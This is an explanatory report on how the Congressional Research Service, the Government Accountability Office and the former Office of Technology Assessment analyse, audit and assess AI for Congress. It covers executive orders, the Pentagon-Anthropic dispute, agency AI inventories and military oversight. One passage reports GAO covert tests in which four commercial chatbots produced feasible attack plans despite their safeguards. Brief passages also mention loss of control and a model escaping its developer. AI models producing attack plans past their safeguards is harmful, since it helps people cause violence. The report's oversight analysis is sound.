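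CRS staff have argued for more than 20 years about how neutral their work should be. In 2004 the director, Daniel Mulhollan, warned that even the appearance of an agenda could make the service "suspect" to one side. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *More Turmoil at the Congressional Research Service*, Louis Fisher, a senior specialist in the separation of powers, replied that everyone agreed the work must be nonpartisan, but that stressing neutrality and balance left "little room for careful, expert analysis". The R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* reported that staff complained in a 2018 memorandum that CRS had become a "neutral compiler of facts and opinions" on some controversial subjects.

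CRS spokesman Stephen Dagadakis told E&E News that analysts do make expert judgments about a policy's likely consequences and avoid only advocating a policy. That is a sensible limit, but the staff complained that analysts were stopping well short of it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a paper on AI and the size of the armed forces, offers substantive analysis while staying within the limits on what the agency may say. The analysts found no statement that the Department of Defense (DOD) meant to use AI to shrink the forces overall. They judged that AI might lead to local changes in staffing rather than immediate cuts across the military, partly because AI creates new work in testing and cybersecurity. They closed with questions for Congress, such as how DOD measures AI's effect on the number of people it needs.

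Neutrality also restricts what analysts do outside work. In 2009 Mulhollan fired Morris Davis, a division chief and former Guantanamo prosecutor, after he criticized the military commissions there in a newspaper article. The Library of Congress's lawyer argued that Davis had broken the service's norms by joining a public controversy, even as a private citizen, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*. This strictness helps both parties trust the service, but it also discourages its AI specialists from correcting bad arguments in public.

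### What the list of AI papers covers

On November 20, 2026, the Congressional Research Service updated its list of papers and videos that focus on AI. The list contains 75 products, counting a video and its podcast version as one.

| Subject | Products |
|---|---|
| General technology and regulation | 13 |
| Defense and national security | 12 |
| Infrastructure | 10 |
| Generative AI | 7 |
| Economics and labor | 7 |
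| Biological sciences | 5 |
| Finance | 5 |
| Health care | 5 |
| Facial recognition and biometrics | 4 |
| Patents and intellectual property | 3 |
| Elections | 2 |
| Right of publicity (control over one's name, image or voice) | 2 |

Judging by titles, about eight of the 75 items concern dangers from the most capable models or from AI agents, though no title mentions loss of control. The eight are the paper on Executive Order 14409, two on the government's dispute with Anthropic, two on biology, a paper and a video on cyberattacks by AI agents, and a legal sidebar on how antitrust law treats companies that work together on AI safety. Another eight items are about data centers.

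The list is a rough guide to what members ask, because it leaves out the memoranda and any paper that discusses AI in passing. A member worried about losing control of AI may have received a long private answer. Still, the pattern makes sense because Congress works through committees. Questions about power lines, banks or medical devices each go to an established committee, while responsibility for a general-purpose model that misbehaves is split among many.

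### What the paper on Executive Order 14409 puts to Congress

On July 9, 2026, five weeks after President Trump signed the order, the Congressional Research Service published a short explanation of it by Chris Jaikaran and colleagues. Most of the order's tasks concern ordinary computer security, although its best-known part is the voluntary review of frontier models before release. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen the defenses of military and civilian systems and to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find and confirm such flaws and distribute fixes. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

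According to the order's text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies for the voluntary review. If it does, the developer can help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing of AI models.

Jaikaran and colleagues describe three main choices for Congress. First, it could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. Second, it could settle what the order leaves open, including the definition of a covered model, who does the technical work and who pays. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request. Third, Congress could weigh the voluntary review against the administration's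 tougher measures, such as the restrictions that the Department of Commerce put on two Anthropic models ten days after the signing.

The most useful part of the paper is its short account of how the review could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also be storing sensitive details about models, which would make its own systems a target. These are expert judgments about consequences, of the kind Dagadakis defended. A committee could turn each one into a question at a hearing. The analysts also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to protecting systems from outside attack. That helps explain why an order on "advanced" AI contains so little about loss of control.

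The paper leaves out whether agencies met the order's first deadlines, which had passed a week before it appeared. A committee overseeing the order would want to know that first. Its list of tasks also includes two voluntary frameworks, one led by the National Security Agency and one by the Treasury, but the order provides for a single framework that the Treasury, DOD and the Department of Homeland Security design together. An aide who relied on the list could send a committee's questions to the wrong agency.

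### The options for regulating AI

Laurie Harris covered AI regulation more broadly in the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on June 4, 2025. By then, Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of the hundreds of bills that had mentioned AI since 2017, and none of those laws created broad powers to regulate AI.

Harris separates three things that a law might regulate: the technology itself, the use of AI across the economy, and its use within one industry. President Biden's 2023 order took the first approach when it required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. No model in use at the time was thought to have reached that level, but one, xAI's Grok-3, had done so by May 2025. Harris warns that rules tied to a particular technology could be rigid, and her figures show that a threshold can go out of date quickly.

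She then sets out what Congress could do:

- **Leave the law as it is** and rely on the powers agencies already have. This avoids new burdens on developers, but states are filling the gap. By late April 2025, legislators in at least 48 of them had introduced more than 1,000 bills mentioning AI that year.
- **Make better use of existing powers.** Congress could have each regulator explain how its powers apply to AI, or order agencies to write a joint framework like the one that has divided responsibility for biotechnology since 1986.
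- **Create new duties**, such as audits by outside firms, assessments of a system's effects, or labels on AI-generated content. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most capable systems, and critics replied that this could shut out start-ups.
- **Support American developers** with shared computing for researchers, facilities for testing, or "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under supervision while exempt from some rules.
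- **Align American rules with those of other countries**, which could ease trade but might be harder to reconcile with competition against China.

Most options come with a bill already introduced in Congress, so the list is useful to an aide who has a few days to draft a bill. Harris is less helpful on the question that divides members most, whether regulation slows innovation. She reports that supporters of regulation expect clearer rules to help developers, that opponents expect the rules to drive away small companies, and that other analysts call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. She does not judge which prediction has more evidence.

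In Harris's defense, there was little evidence to judge in mid-2025. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law of its kind, had begun to apply only that February. Harris reported that Meta and Apple had held back some products in Europe and blamed European rules. Their account is some evidence, although both companies had an interest in blaming the rules. She notes that the technical problem of getting AI systems to follow human goals remains unsolved, but she offers Congress no option aimed specifically at it.

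### The Pentagon and Anthropic as a test

The dispute that led DOD to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk set the president against an American company in an election year. CRS covered it in two papers. Kelley Sayler's Insight, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), appeared on March 13, two weeks after the ban. In May, Harris and colleagues published an In Focus on competition and innovation, which they revised in July and October.

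Sayler is at her best on facts that are awkward for both sides. DOD was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without further human action. This was one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. Sayler also explains that military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can satisfy by deciding to deploy a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Many people wrongly assume that the policy requires a person to approve each attack.

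Her options for Congress are less balanced. Congress could increase oversight by writing DOD's weapons policy into law, requiring more notice of how DOD uses AI, or cutting off funds for certain uses, all of which would constrain DOD. She lists no option for a member who thinks the company had too much say over lawful military operations, such as a law preventing suppliers from setting such conditions. Even without a recommendation, leaving out that option can favor one side.

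Harris and colleagues had to judge whether the government's actions would hurt Anthropic financially. In the May version, the Congressional Research Service gave one paragraph to information suggesting little effect and another to information suggesting a large one, though the evidence was less evenly balanced. The DOD contract was worth up to $200 million, or 1.4% of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in February. By May the company's figure was above $47 billion. The second paragraph relied on Anthropic's own claim of irreparable harm and on one real uncertainty, how many of its business customers were government contractors that might leave. Saying in one sentence that the direct loss was small and the indirect loss unknown would have been just as neutral and more informative.

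The same paper gives more space to Anthropic's position than to the government's. It quotes Anthropic's reasons for its two conditions but omits DOD's demand to use the models for "all lawful purposes", which Sayler's paper includes. In its discussion of innovation, everyone it quotes about the supply-chain label (trade groups, former defense officials and Microsoft) objects to it. The May version mentioned Anthropic's "stated goal" of building safe systems in a question for Congress about whether restricting the company's models would make government services less reliable. The Congressional Research Service dropped that question in the October version. Some of the imbalance may be due to the two-page limit and to DOD making its case mostly through announcements.

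The most serious mistake concerned a court ruling. Anthropic's two lawsuits challenged labels that DOD had imposed under two different laws. In March a California judge blocked the label under the first law and the president's order to other agencies, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the second. In its April 21 update, the Congressional Research Service wrongly said that the appeals court had undone the California ruling. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, a law firm's note for clients, explains that the court order covered one label while the other label stayed in force. An aide who trusted the update would have thought that civilian agencies again had to give up Claude, when the General Services Administration had in fact put it back on its purchasing lists. Harris and colleagues described the two cases correctly two weeks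 later, but the Insight was still on the November list.

CRS analysts dated a British government report on frontier models to 2024 instead of 2025 and later corrected the date. Outsiders can find such errors because a 2018 law made successive versions of CRS reports public.

### Is CRS too slow and too thinly staffed?

The regulation report is the best evidence that CRS is slow. Members looking for an overview of their options still get this one, which is a year and a half old and predates Executive Order 14409, the dispute with Anthropic and the export restrictions of June 2026. CRS compensates with short papers, which come out within weeks and which analysts can revise. In April 2026, the newest item under general technology and regulation in the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Focused CRS Products* (2026) was a video. By November, eight newer products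 were listed above it. But a member who reads only the short papers learns about each event separately and has to work out alone how it changes the options.

Harris, Sayler and Ling Zhu, who writes on computing infrastructure, are named on 24 of the 75 products. If one of them left, Congress would lose a good part of its published expertise on AI. CRS can argue that most of members' questions about AI concern law, economics or health policy, and that it has specialists in all three. This argument holds for most of the products but is weaker for frontier models, because the papers on them rely on tests published by companies and other governments. That reliance is one reason for proposals to give Congress a new technology office.

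Limited funding makes hiring difficult. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress and a former CRS director, told senators that the Library's funding had been flat since fiscal year 2024. Newlen (2026), in *Statement of Robert R. Newlen*, put the Library's staff at about 3,100, down from more than 5,000 in the early 1990s. These figures cover the whole Library, not just CRS.

AI might eventually relieve the analysts of routine work. CRS and the Library tested six language models on one routine task, summarizing bills, and judged fewer than 3% of 3,000 summaries acceptable. Newlen did not date the test or name the models, and models have improved so quickly that the figure may be out of date. He wants money for a system trained on legislative data, and warned that the plan would probably be obsolete if Congress waited another year.

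### Do members use the work?

Members use the service, though not always for analysis. Kevin Kosar, who covered the Postal Service at CRS until 2014, recalled that an aide with a law degree once called for help answering a voter who wanted to know why the Postal Service was "stockpiling ammunition" (Kosar 2015). He later complained in the R Street Institute's *Move to open CRS reports spotlights agency's climate debate* that Congress treated CRS as "a kind of help desk". Such calls leave analysts less time for reports on AI, but they also show that aides trust CRS to tell them when a rumor is false.

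There is much less evidence that the AI papers have changed a vote or a bill. The trade news site MeriTalk covered the July version of the paper on Anthropic and listed bills from Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand that would limit the military's use of AI. The bills resemble some of Sayler's options, but she cited related bills in her April update, so the ideas may just as easily have passed from members to CRS.

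The memoranda probably matter more, because an analyst writes each one for an office that has asked for it and may be about to act. They usually become public only if the requesting office releases them. In 2006, a memorandum on domestic surveillance written for Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, became public, and the committee's Republican chairman, Peter Hoekstra, accused CRS of partisanship. The episode shows that members use the memoranda in political fights, and why CRS wants to keep them private. CRS could publish yearly counts of its AI memoranda by subject without naming any office, which would at least show whether members are asking about loss of control.

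## How the Government Accountability Office audits and tests AI

The Congressional Research Service lays out Congress's options on AI and leaves the choice to members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also works for Congress, but its auditors read agencies' contracts and internal records, question the officials in charge, and publish recommendations to specific agencies, which are not required to follow them.

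### How an audit starts and what it can compel

Members of Congress can ask GAO directly for an audit. Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey, both Democrats in the minority, requested the review of generative AI that GAO published in July 2025. Because the minority can make requests, the president's party cannot easily prevent GAO from auditing federal agencies. Senators can also call for an audit in the report that accompanies a bill, as they did for GAO's October 2026 review of responsible AI in the Department of Defense (DOD).

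GAO's staff turn the request into a few questions, choose which agencies or cases to examine, collect documents and interview officials. Government auditing standards require enough evidence to give each finding a reasonable basis. The generative AI review took 13 months, and some of the products it covered had probably changed by the end.

Before publishing a report, GAO sends a draft to the agency it reviewed and asks whether the agency agrees. In a 2023 draft, GAO recommended that the White House budget office publish a roadmap for its AI guidance. The office objected that President Biden's executive order on AI, signed after GAO had sent the draft, already listed the planned actions and their deadlines. GAO kept the recommendation but noted in the final report that the order would satisfy it.

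An agency that disagrees with a recommendation may do nothing. In the same audit, GAO recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to plan for regulating AI. The office did not agree, and seven months after publication GAO had received no update. GAO can leave such a recommendation open on its public website and keep asking. It can also turn to Congress, as it did in October 2026 when it suggested that members consider directing DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. DOD would have to comply if Congress passed a law requiring it to.

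### The 2021 accountability framework

Auditors need a standard for judging an agency's conduct, but in 2021 few federal laws dealt specifically with AI. That June, GAO published an accountability framework of 31 practices, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. It drew the practices from published research, interviews, and a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits, then had officials and specialists check them.

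Each practice comes with questions for the agency and instructions for the auditor. The auditor collects and reviews documents, and interviews people to check whether the documents match what happens.

| Principle | Practices | A question for the agency | Evidence the auditors collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | How much risk will the agency accept from this system? | Risk plans, policies, organization charts |
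| Data | 8 | Do the data represent the people the system serves? | Records of where the data came from, samples of training data |
| Performance | 9 | Does the system work less well for some groups? | Test plans and results, the model and its code |
| Monitoring | 5 | How far may the data or the model's behavior change before someone must act? | Monitoring plans and schedules, records of corrections |

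MITRE's assurance process overlaps with much of this, but MITRE's engineers look for ways a system could fail, while GAO's auditors look for proof that the agency checked for such failures and acted on what it found.

### How auditors would examine a benefits system

Suppose a department buys software that scores applications for disability payments. Applications with low scores go straight to payment, and those with high scores go to a caseworker as possible fraud.

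The auditors would begin with governance by asking what the software is for. "Reducing fraud" is too vague to audit, but they could check a goal such as cutting improper payments by a tenth within two years without delaying honest applicants by more than a week. They would ask managers and caseworkers separately what the goal is, because different answers would suggest that nobody had explained it. They would also ask who can order corrections or switch the software off.

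GAO advises agencies buying AI to secure access to the supplier's data, models and settings in the contract. Without that access, both the agency and GAO's auditors might be unable to examine the software at all.

Auditors would also check the system against current rules. Under White House guidance from April 2025, an agency must decide whether a use of AI is "high-impact", for example because it affects people's access to benefits. If it is, the agency must complete an impact assessment before deploying the system. Auditors could easily show that an agency broke this rule if its assessment was dated a month after the launch.

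The auditors would next examine the training data. If the supplier trained the software on ten years of the department's fraud cases, and investigators in those years had concentrated on a few cities, the software could learn to treat an address in one of them as a sign of fraud, although the records show only where investigators had looked. GAO tells auditors to sample the training data and run their own statistics, which could reveal the pattern. They would also check that the supplier had not tested the software on applications already used to train it, because such a test overstates how well the software will later perform.

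To assess performance, the auditors would rerun some of the tests and compare the results across groups of applicants. Suppose 10,000 honest people apply, 9,000 of them online and 1,000 on paper. The software wrongly flags 180 of the online applicants (2%) and 120 of the paper applicants (12%). The overall error rate is only 3%, but an honest person who applies on paper is six times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one who applies online.

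GAO also calls for evidence about human review, including how the work is divided between people and software. If the department has caseworkers review every flag, and each caseworker receives 80 in an eight-hour day, they have six minutes for each one. A person that busy will probably accept most of what the software suggests, whatever the procedure requires.

Monitoring covers what happens after the launch. Data drift means the incoming information no longer resembles the training data, as when a recession brings many younger applicants. Model drift means the same information now calls for a different answer. If Congress allowed recipients to earn more from part-time work, income that once suggested fraud might become legal. The department should have decided in advance how much drift it would tolerate and kept records of what it did when drift exceeded that limit. The auditors would also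 ask whether the software was still worth having, and under what conditions the department could extend it to other benefits.

An auditor can do most of this without understanding how the model works internally, which makes the framework practical for an office whose audits range from farm programs to fighter jets. If a department kept no records, auditors will find serious problems within days. But many of GAO's questions begin with "to what extent", and GAO sets no pass mark. The department decides how much risk is acceptable, so auditors could more easily show that it exceeded its own limit for wrong flags than that the limit was too high.

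The framework also predates ChatGPT by more than a year. It assumes that somebody can provide the training data, which a department that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot do. One participant in GAO's forum had suggested that when tests cannot give enough confidence in a system, the options are to rely on it less, supervise it more closely, or redesign it to make it easier to test. A department using a frontier model can still do the first two.

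GAO continues to promote the framework, for example in its testimony on AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In its *AI Strategy* (2026), GAO promised to hold its own use of AI to the standards it applies to others. Staff must review AI-generated material before using it in an audit, and must disclose it. But GAO rated its own data practices at the lowest of three maturity levels. It had not yet created a system for recording where its data come from, which is the first data practice it expects of agencies.

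### Counting the government's AI

Auditors can examine an AI system only if they know it exists. A use case inventory is the list of AI applications that a US agency reports each year, including planned ones. A 2020 executive order introduced these lists, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022.

In December 2023 GAO published a review of the lists of AI uses at 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 uses for fiscal year 2022, and three said they had none. Only about 200 of the uses were in operation. The auditors compared each list with the federal instructions for preparing it and found that only five of the 20 agencies had given complete information. Some of the others had left out basic facts, such as whether a system was in use. Two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

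GAO also checked whether agencies had met their other legal duties on AI. Ten had met them fully, 12 had met them in part, and one was exempt. The personnel office had not created or updated a job category for AI staff, so the government could not easily count them either. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten of those agencies agreed with all the recommendations they received.

By July 2025 the lists were much longer. GAO selected 11 agencies because they had reported using or planning generative AI. Their total AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative uses rose from 32 to 282, accounting for almost half of the increase. GAO took the totals from the agencies' lists and asked each agency to confirm which of its entries were generative.

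That growth is real, but agencies had far fewer than 282 generative uses in operation. Of the 282, 84 had only a stated need and a written purpose, and another 75 were still being bought or developed. Changes in the instructions also affected the count. The totals at the Department of Energy and NASA fell because new guidance clarified what counted as research. An entry can be a chatbot for a whole department or a small tool for one office, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses or how much harm it could do.

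About 61% of the generative AI uses were for internal work, such as summarizing documents. Services to the public, which would include most benefits systems, made up 15%. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policies, such as data privacy rules, could limit their use of generative AI. GAO reported this as a challenge, but a privacy rule that stops an agency from entering medical records into a chatbot may be working as intended.

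### Buying AI and governing it in the military

GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases at four agencies also shows how agencies can fail to carry out central guidance. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to use an online library, developed by the General Services Administration, to share what they learned from buying AI. Officials at all four agencies, including the General Services Administration, said they were not ready to contribute because their own policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons.

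The lessons would include contract terms on data rights and testing, which determine whether anyone can audit a system later. The four agencies have since agreed to collect these lessons, but the lessons still need to be applied.

Neither count of use cases included DOD. GAO left DOD out of the 2023 review because it had recently audited the department's AI separately, and the public inventory exempts DOD. The October 2026 report therefore offers an unusual view of military AI from people with access. In it, GAO examined "Responsible AI", DOD's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on ethical principles that DOD adopted in 2020, six broader commitments from 2021, and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks.

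GAO surveyed ten parts of DOD in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers were uneven, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

- Four of the ten said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's commitments on responsible AI.
- Four had not identified the project's operational risks.
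- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use.
- Nine had set up an oversight body, or begun to.

Creating a committee is easier than writing a safety requirement into a weapon's specifications, and the answers fit that pattern. But a system without such a requirement may still be safe, since its engineers may have dealt with the danger under another heading. GAO cautioned that ten cases could not represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The sample can support the claim in Eisner (2026), *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that DOD's AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely.

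The evidence about the central oversight office is firmer because it does not depend on a sample. The responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials thought the division was unlikely to hire while DOD was restructuring it. The council where different parts of the department were supposed to settle problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials at four of the ten surveyed components told GAO that collaboration could have helped them during that gap. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the plan were unfinished.

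GAO recommended that DOD give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and DOD accepted both recommendations. Neither would be expensive. Three people cannot follow 378 projects closely, and in January the secretary of defense had ordered the department to speed up its use of AI.

### How many recommendations agencies have carried out

GAO tracks each recommendation separately and marks it as implemented only after checking what the agency did. The 2023 review is the best test of whether agencies act on the recommendations, because it made the most, 35, and agencies have had the longest to respond. In updates from 2024, GAO had marked three of the first 23 as implemented and 20 as open. Those 23 cover the White House offices, the personnel office, and departments from Agriculture to State.

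That is a poor record for the first seven or eight months, though several departments had promised to finish by the end of 2024 or early 2025 and some have probably done so. The recommendations still listed as open were also at very different stages. The White House budget office had issued all the guidance GAO wanted except a template for agencies' plans. The Department of Homeland Security had submitted a new inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps. Other agencies had sent no update.

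A closed recommendation can also mislead. In July 2024, GAO decided that President Biden's executive order had fulfilled its recommendation for a public roadmap, but President Trump revoked the order six months later.

GAO closed an earlier recommendation to DOD on AI strategy after the department issued a new strategy in November 2023, partly because the new strategy included the four principles of GAO's accountability framework. This shows that the framework has influenced official policy. It is much weaker evidence that anyone monitors a particular weapon more carefully, and the 2025 survey suggests that practice was still uneven two years later.

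GAO has also had to address staffing plans repeatedly. In an earlier audit of DOD's AI workforce, it found that the department's personnel plan was inconsistent with its other strategies. The six recommendations from 2026, four on purchases and two on responsible AI, are too recent to show results. The agencies accepted all six, which is a better start than in 2023, but they may still not carry them out. Nearly all the recommendations still open from the 2023 review had been accepted at least in part or had met with no objection.

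### The limits of auditing

An auditor mainly checks whether an agency follows a given rule, plan or accepted practice. This works well when the rule is clear. For example, one of DOD's ethical principles is that AI must be "governable", which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That principle bears directly on loss of control, and auditors could ask a weapons program for proof that its off switch works.

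GAO would have much more trouble auditing the government's readiness for a frontier model that escaped its developer's control, because no agency's main duty is to prepare for that. In its technology assessments, GAO can study dangers that the rules do not yet cover, but these assessments offer policy options and do not hold any agency to account.

Rules can also change during an audit. GAO surveyed DOD's projects in 2025 about commitments made in 2021. The January 2026 strategy added that responsible AI should use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military uses. An auditor applying that standard might have to record a supplier's ban on some military use as a failing, even if the ban was meant for safety. GAO can point out that a standard is weak or contradictory, but the executive branch and Congress write most of the standards.

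Auditors can sometimes collect evidence without relying on anyone's account. In covert tests in spring 2026, GAO obtained viable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots' safeguards reacted but did not stop them from producing the plans. Company officials generally replied that they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

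For AI inside the government, GAO depends much more on what agencies report. In the 2025 review, it checked the inventories for duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. Such checks are less likely to catch a system that nobody listed than a form that someone filled in badly. DOD officials thought the true number of their AI uses was probably higher than 378. When GAO was choosing purchases to audit, one agency's leaders suggested a recent system that was missing from the public inventory, and the auditors might not have heard of it otherwise.

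GAO could find more of these systems by comparing the inventories with agencies' contracts, which its auditors know how to read. It would still miss AI that a supplier adds to software an agency already owns, such as the chatbot that appeared in the General Services Administration's maintenance program.

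## Technology assessment for Congress

Legislators can ask for a technology assessment when they have to make decisions about a technology whose main effects are still to come. Analysts estimate what the technology is likely to do and compare the possible responses. GAO's auditors, by contrast, can tell Congress whether an agency handled its AI properly only after the agency has acted.

### How an assessment differs from an audit or a research brief

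If a department used software to score applications for disability payments, an auditor would check whether the department had tested it before launch and followed its own rules. A CRS analyst would summarize the law and any pending bills in a few pages. Analysts assessing the technology would ask what might happen if most benefits offices were using such software in ten years. They would consider which applicants and caseworkers would gain or lose, what side effects could follow, and what Congress, agencies or suppliers could do about them.

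GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) defines an assessment as a thorough and balanced analysis of how an innovation affects society, the environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed effects. Delayed effects are the hardest to study. Representative Emilio Daddario, who proposed a federal assessment board in 1967, sorted a technology's consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), he wanted assessors to concentrate on short-term effects that they could predict with useful confidence. That rule would work for studying a data center's electricity use, but a study of AI that followed it would give little attention to loss of control.

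### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s Congress got most of its scientific advice from the executive branch. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often relied on the scientists who had thought up a program and would spend its money. Some members wanted CRS or GAO to provide independent advice, which might have been cheaper. Congress instead created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through the Technology Assessment Act of 1972 and first funded it for fiscal year 1974.

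A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, set OTA's policies and appointed its director, who was a nonvoting member of the board. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House. A council of outside experts and the heads of GAO and CRS advised the board.

Only a committee chair, OTA's board, or its director, after consulting the board, could request a study. A chair could also make a request on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's staff then worked out the details of the question with contractors and an advisory panel, gathered evidence and expert opinion, and sent the draft to outside reviewers. The report laid out choices for Congress without recommending one. A study often took 18 months or more.

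OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 for most of the agency's last decade, so OTA depended heavily on contractors for specialized knowledge.

OTA was also meant to warn the country early and to answer committees' immediate questions, two purposes that were hard to combine. Its second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, favored early warning. He had OTA publish its own list of priorities, from space technology to the effects of technology on jobs, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. A director who chooses the topics can spot a problem before any committee asks about it, but may also spend Congress's money on studies no committee wants.

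### Why Congress closed it in 1995

Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they began with Congress's own offices. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill that ended OTA's funding, conceded that it had "done a good job" but argued that CRS, GAO and the National Academies could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while OTA was under threat, noted that OTA's critics were repeating concerns raised before it was created.

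Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that CRS was busy with members' requests. Some Republicans also wanted to save the work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to CRS, and Henry Hyde supported him, saying the plan would cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million while preserving OTA's function. The House adopted a transfer to CRS, but a Senate committee thought the move would "substantially harm" CRS, and the final law left it out.

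Over the years, critics had also complained that OTA was slow and biased. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. The best-known complaint of bias concerned OTA's work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the plan. OTA's director had three analysts review the disputed paper on the plan, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defense.

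The charge of slowness is easier to support than the charge of bias. The critics' main evidence of bias was the opinions of the people involved and a finding that a president's program would not work, which his party would have disliked whether or not it was correct. But Republicans had a reason to think of OTA as the other party's office even if every report was fair. Although its board was evenly split between the parties, committee chairs could order studies themselves, and Democrats had held every House chair throughout OTA's existence.

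Congress closed OTA but never repealed the 1972 law. It could bring the office back by providing money and appointing a new board.

### How GAO took up the work

In 2001 Congress set aside up to $500,000 for GAO to try a technology assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics at the border, with advice from 35 outside experts on the technology and its effects on privacy. Congress made the work permanent in 2008, but GAO published only 16 assessments between 2002 and April 2020. In January 2019 it formed a larger group, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. In *Science and Technology*, Persons (2019) told a House committee that the team had 59 people with advanced degrees by that November and that GAO planned for as many as 140 staff.

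After an early look at the literature and some interviews, GAO's team decides what to leave out of the study. It then writes a policy objective, which must state what the options should achieve without favoring one course of action. For a 2020 study of AI in health care, the objective was to find options that could "maximize benefits and mitigate challenges" of AI tools for patient care. That sounds neutral, but it makes it easier to propose improvements to the tools than to ask whether hospitals should use them. Richard Sclove made a similar criticism of OTA in a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, arguing that the agency's appearance of objectivity hid the value judgments involved in framing any study.

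Analysts usually review published research and interview officials and companies. They often hold an expert meeting, which the National Academies help organize, and may also visit sites. For a study of rapid tests for infectious diseases, they visited the developers and saw the devices. Some teams use a standard scale to rate how close a technology is to practical use.

GAO's analysts collect possible policy options from the literature and experts, drop those outside the study's scope, and compare the rest on matters such as cost, legal obstacles, speed and unintended consequences. GAO's handbook tells them not to rank the options overall. GAO addresses the options to policymakers in general, including legislatures, agencies, standards bodies and companies, so no particular policymaker is accountable if an option is ignored. Outside experts and the relevant agencies comment on the draft.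 In 2019 an assessment took 8 to 16 months.

### Generative AI's effects on people and the environment

In April 2025 GAO published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. Its main finding was that nobody outside the companies could measure these effects well. Developers generally did not report how much energy and water their models used. Most estimates covered the electricity used to train a model and the resulting carbon emissions, and few covered water use. GAO cited an International Energy Agency figure that data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2022 and might use 6% in 2026, but could not tell how much of that was for generative AI.

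According to 404 Media's *Even the U.S. Government Says AI Requires Massive Amounts of Water*, the full assessment's figures for particular models included 552 metric tons of carbon for training OpenAI's GPT-3 and 8,930 for a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. GPT-3 was almost five years old when the assessment came out. Training the same model causes lower emissions in the Northwest, where hydropower provides 44% of the electricity, than in the Midwest, where coal provides 38%. A single emissions figure for a model is therefore of limited use unless the developer also says where it trained the model.

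GAO described five risks and challenges related to human effects, including unsafe systems, which may give false information, produce undesirable content or help people do harm. GAO wrote that definite statements about the risks were difficult to make because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information private.

| Type of effect | Policy option | A drawback GAO noted |
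|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Keep current efforts | May not fully address the problems |
| Environmental | Improve data collection and reporting | Companies may regard the data as proprietary |
| Environmental | Encourage more efficient models and equipment | Companies may resist until the costs are clearer |
| Human | Keep current efforts | Existing policies may miss harms specific to generative AI |
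| Human | Encourage the use of AI risk frameworks | Testing may be inadequate, costly and slow |
| Human | Share best practices and set standards | Agreement takes time and resources |

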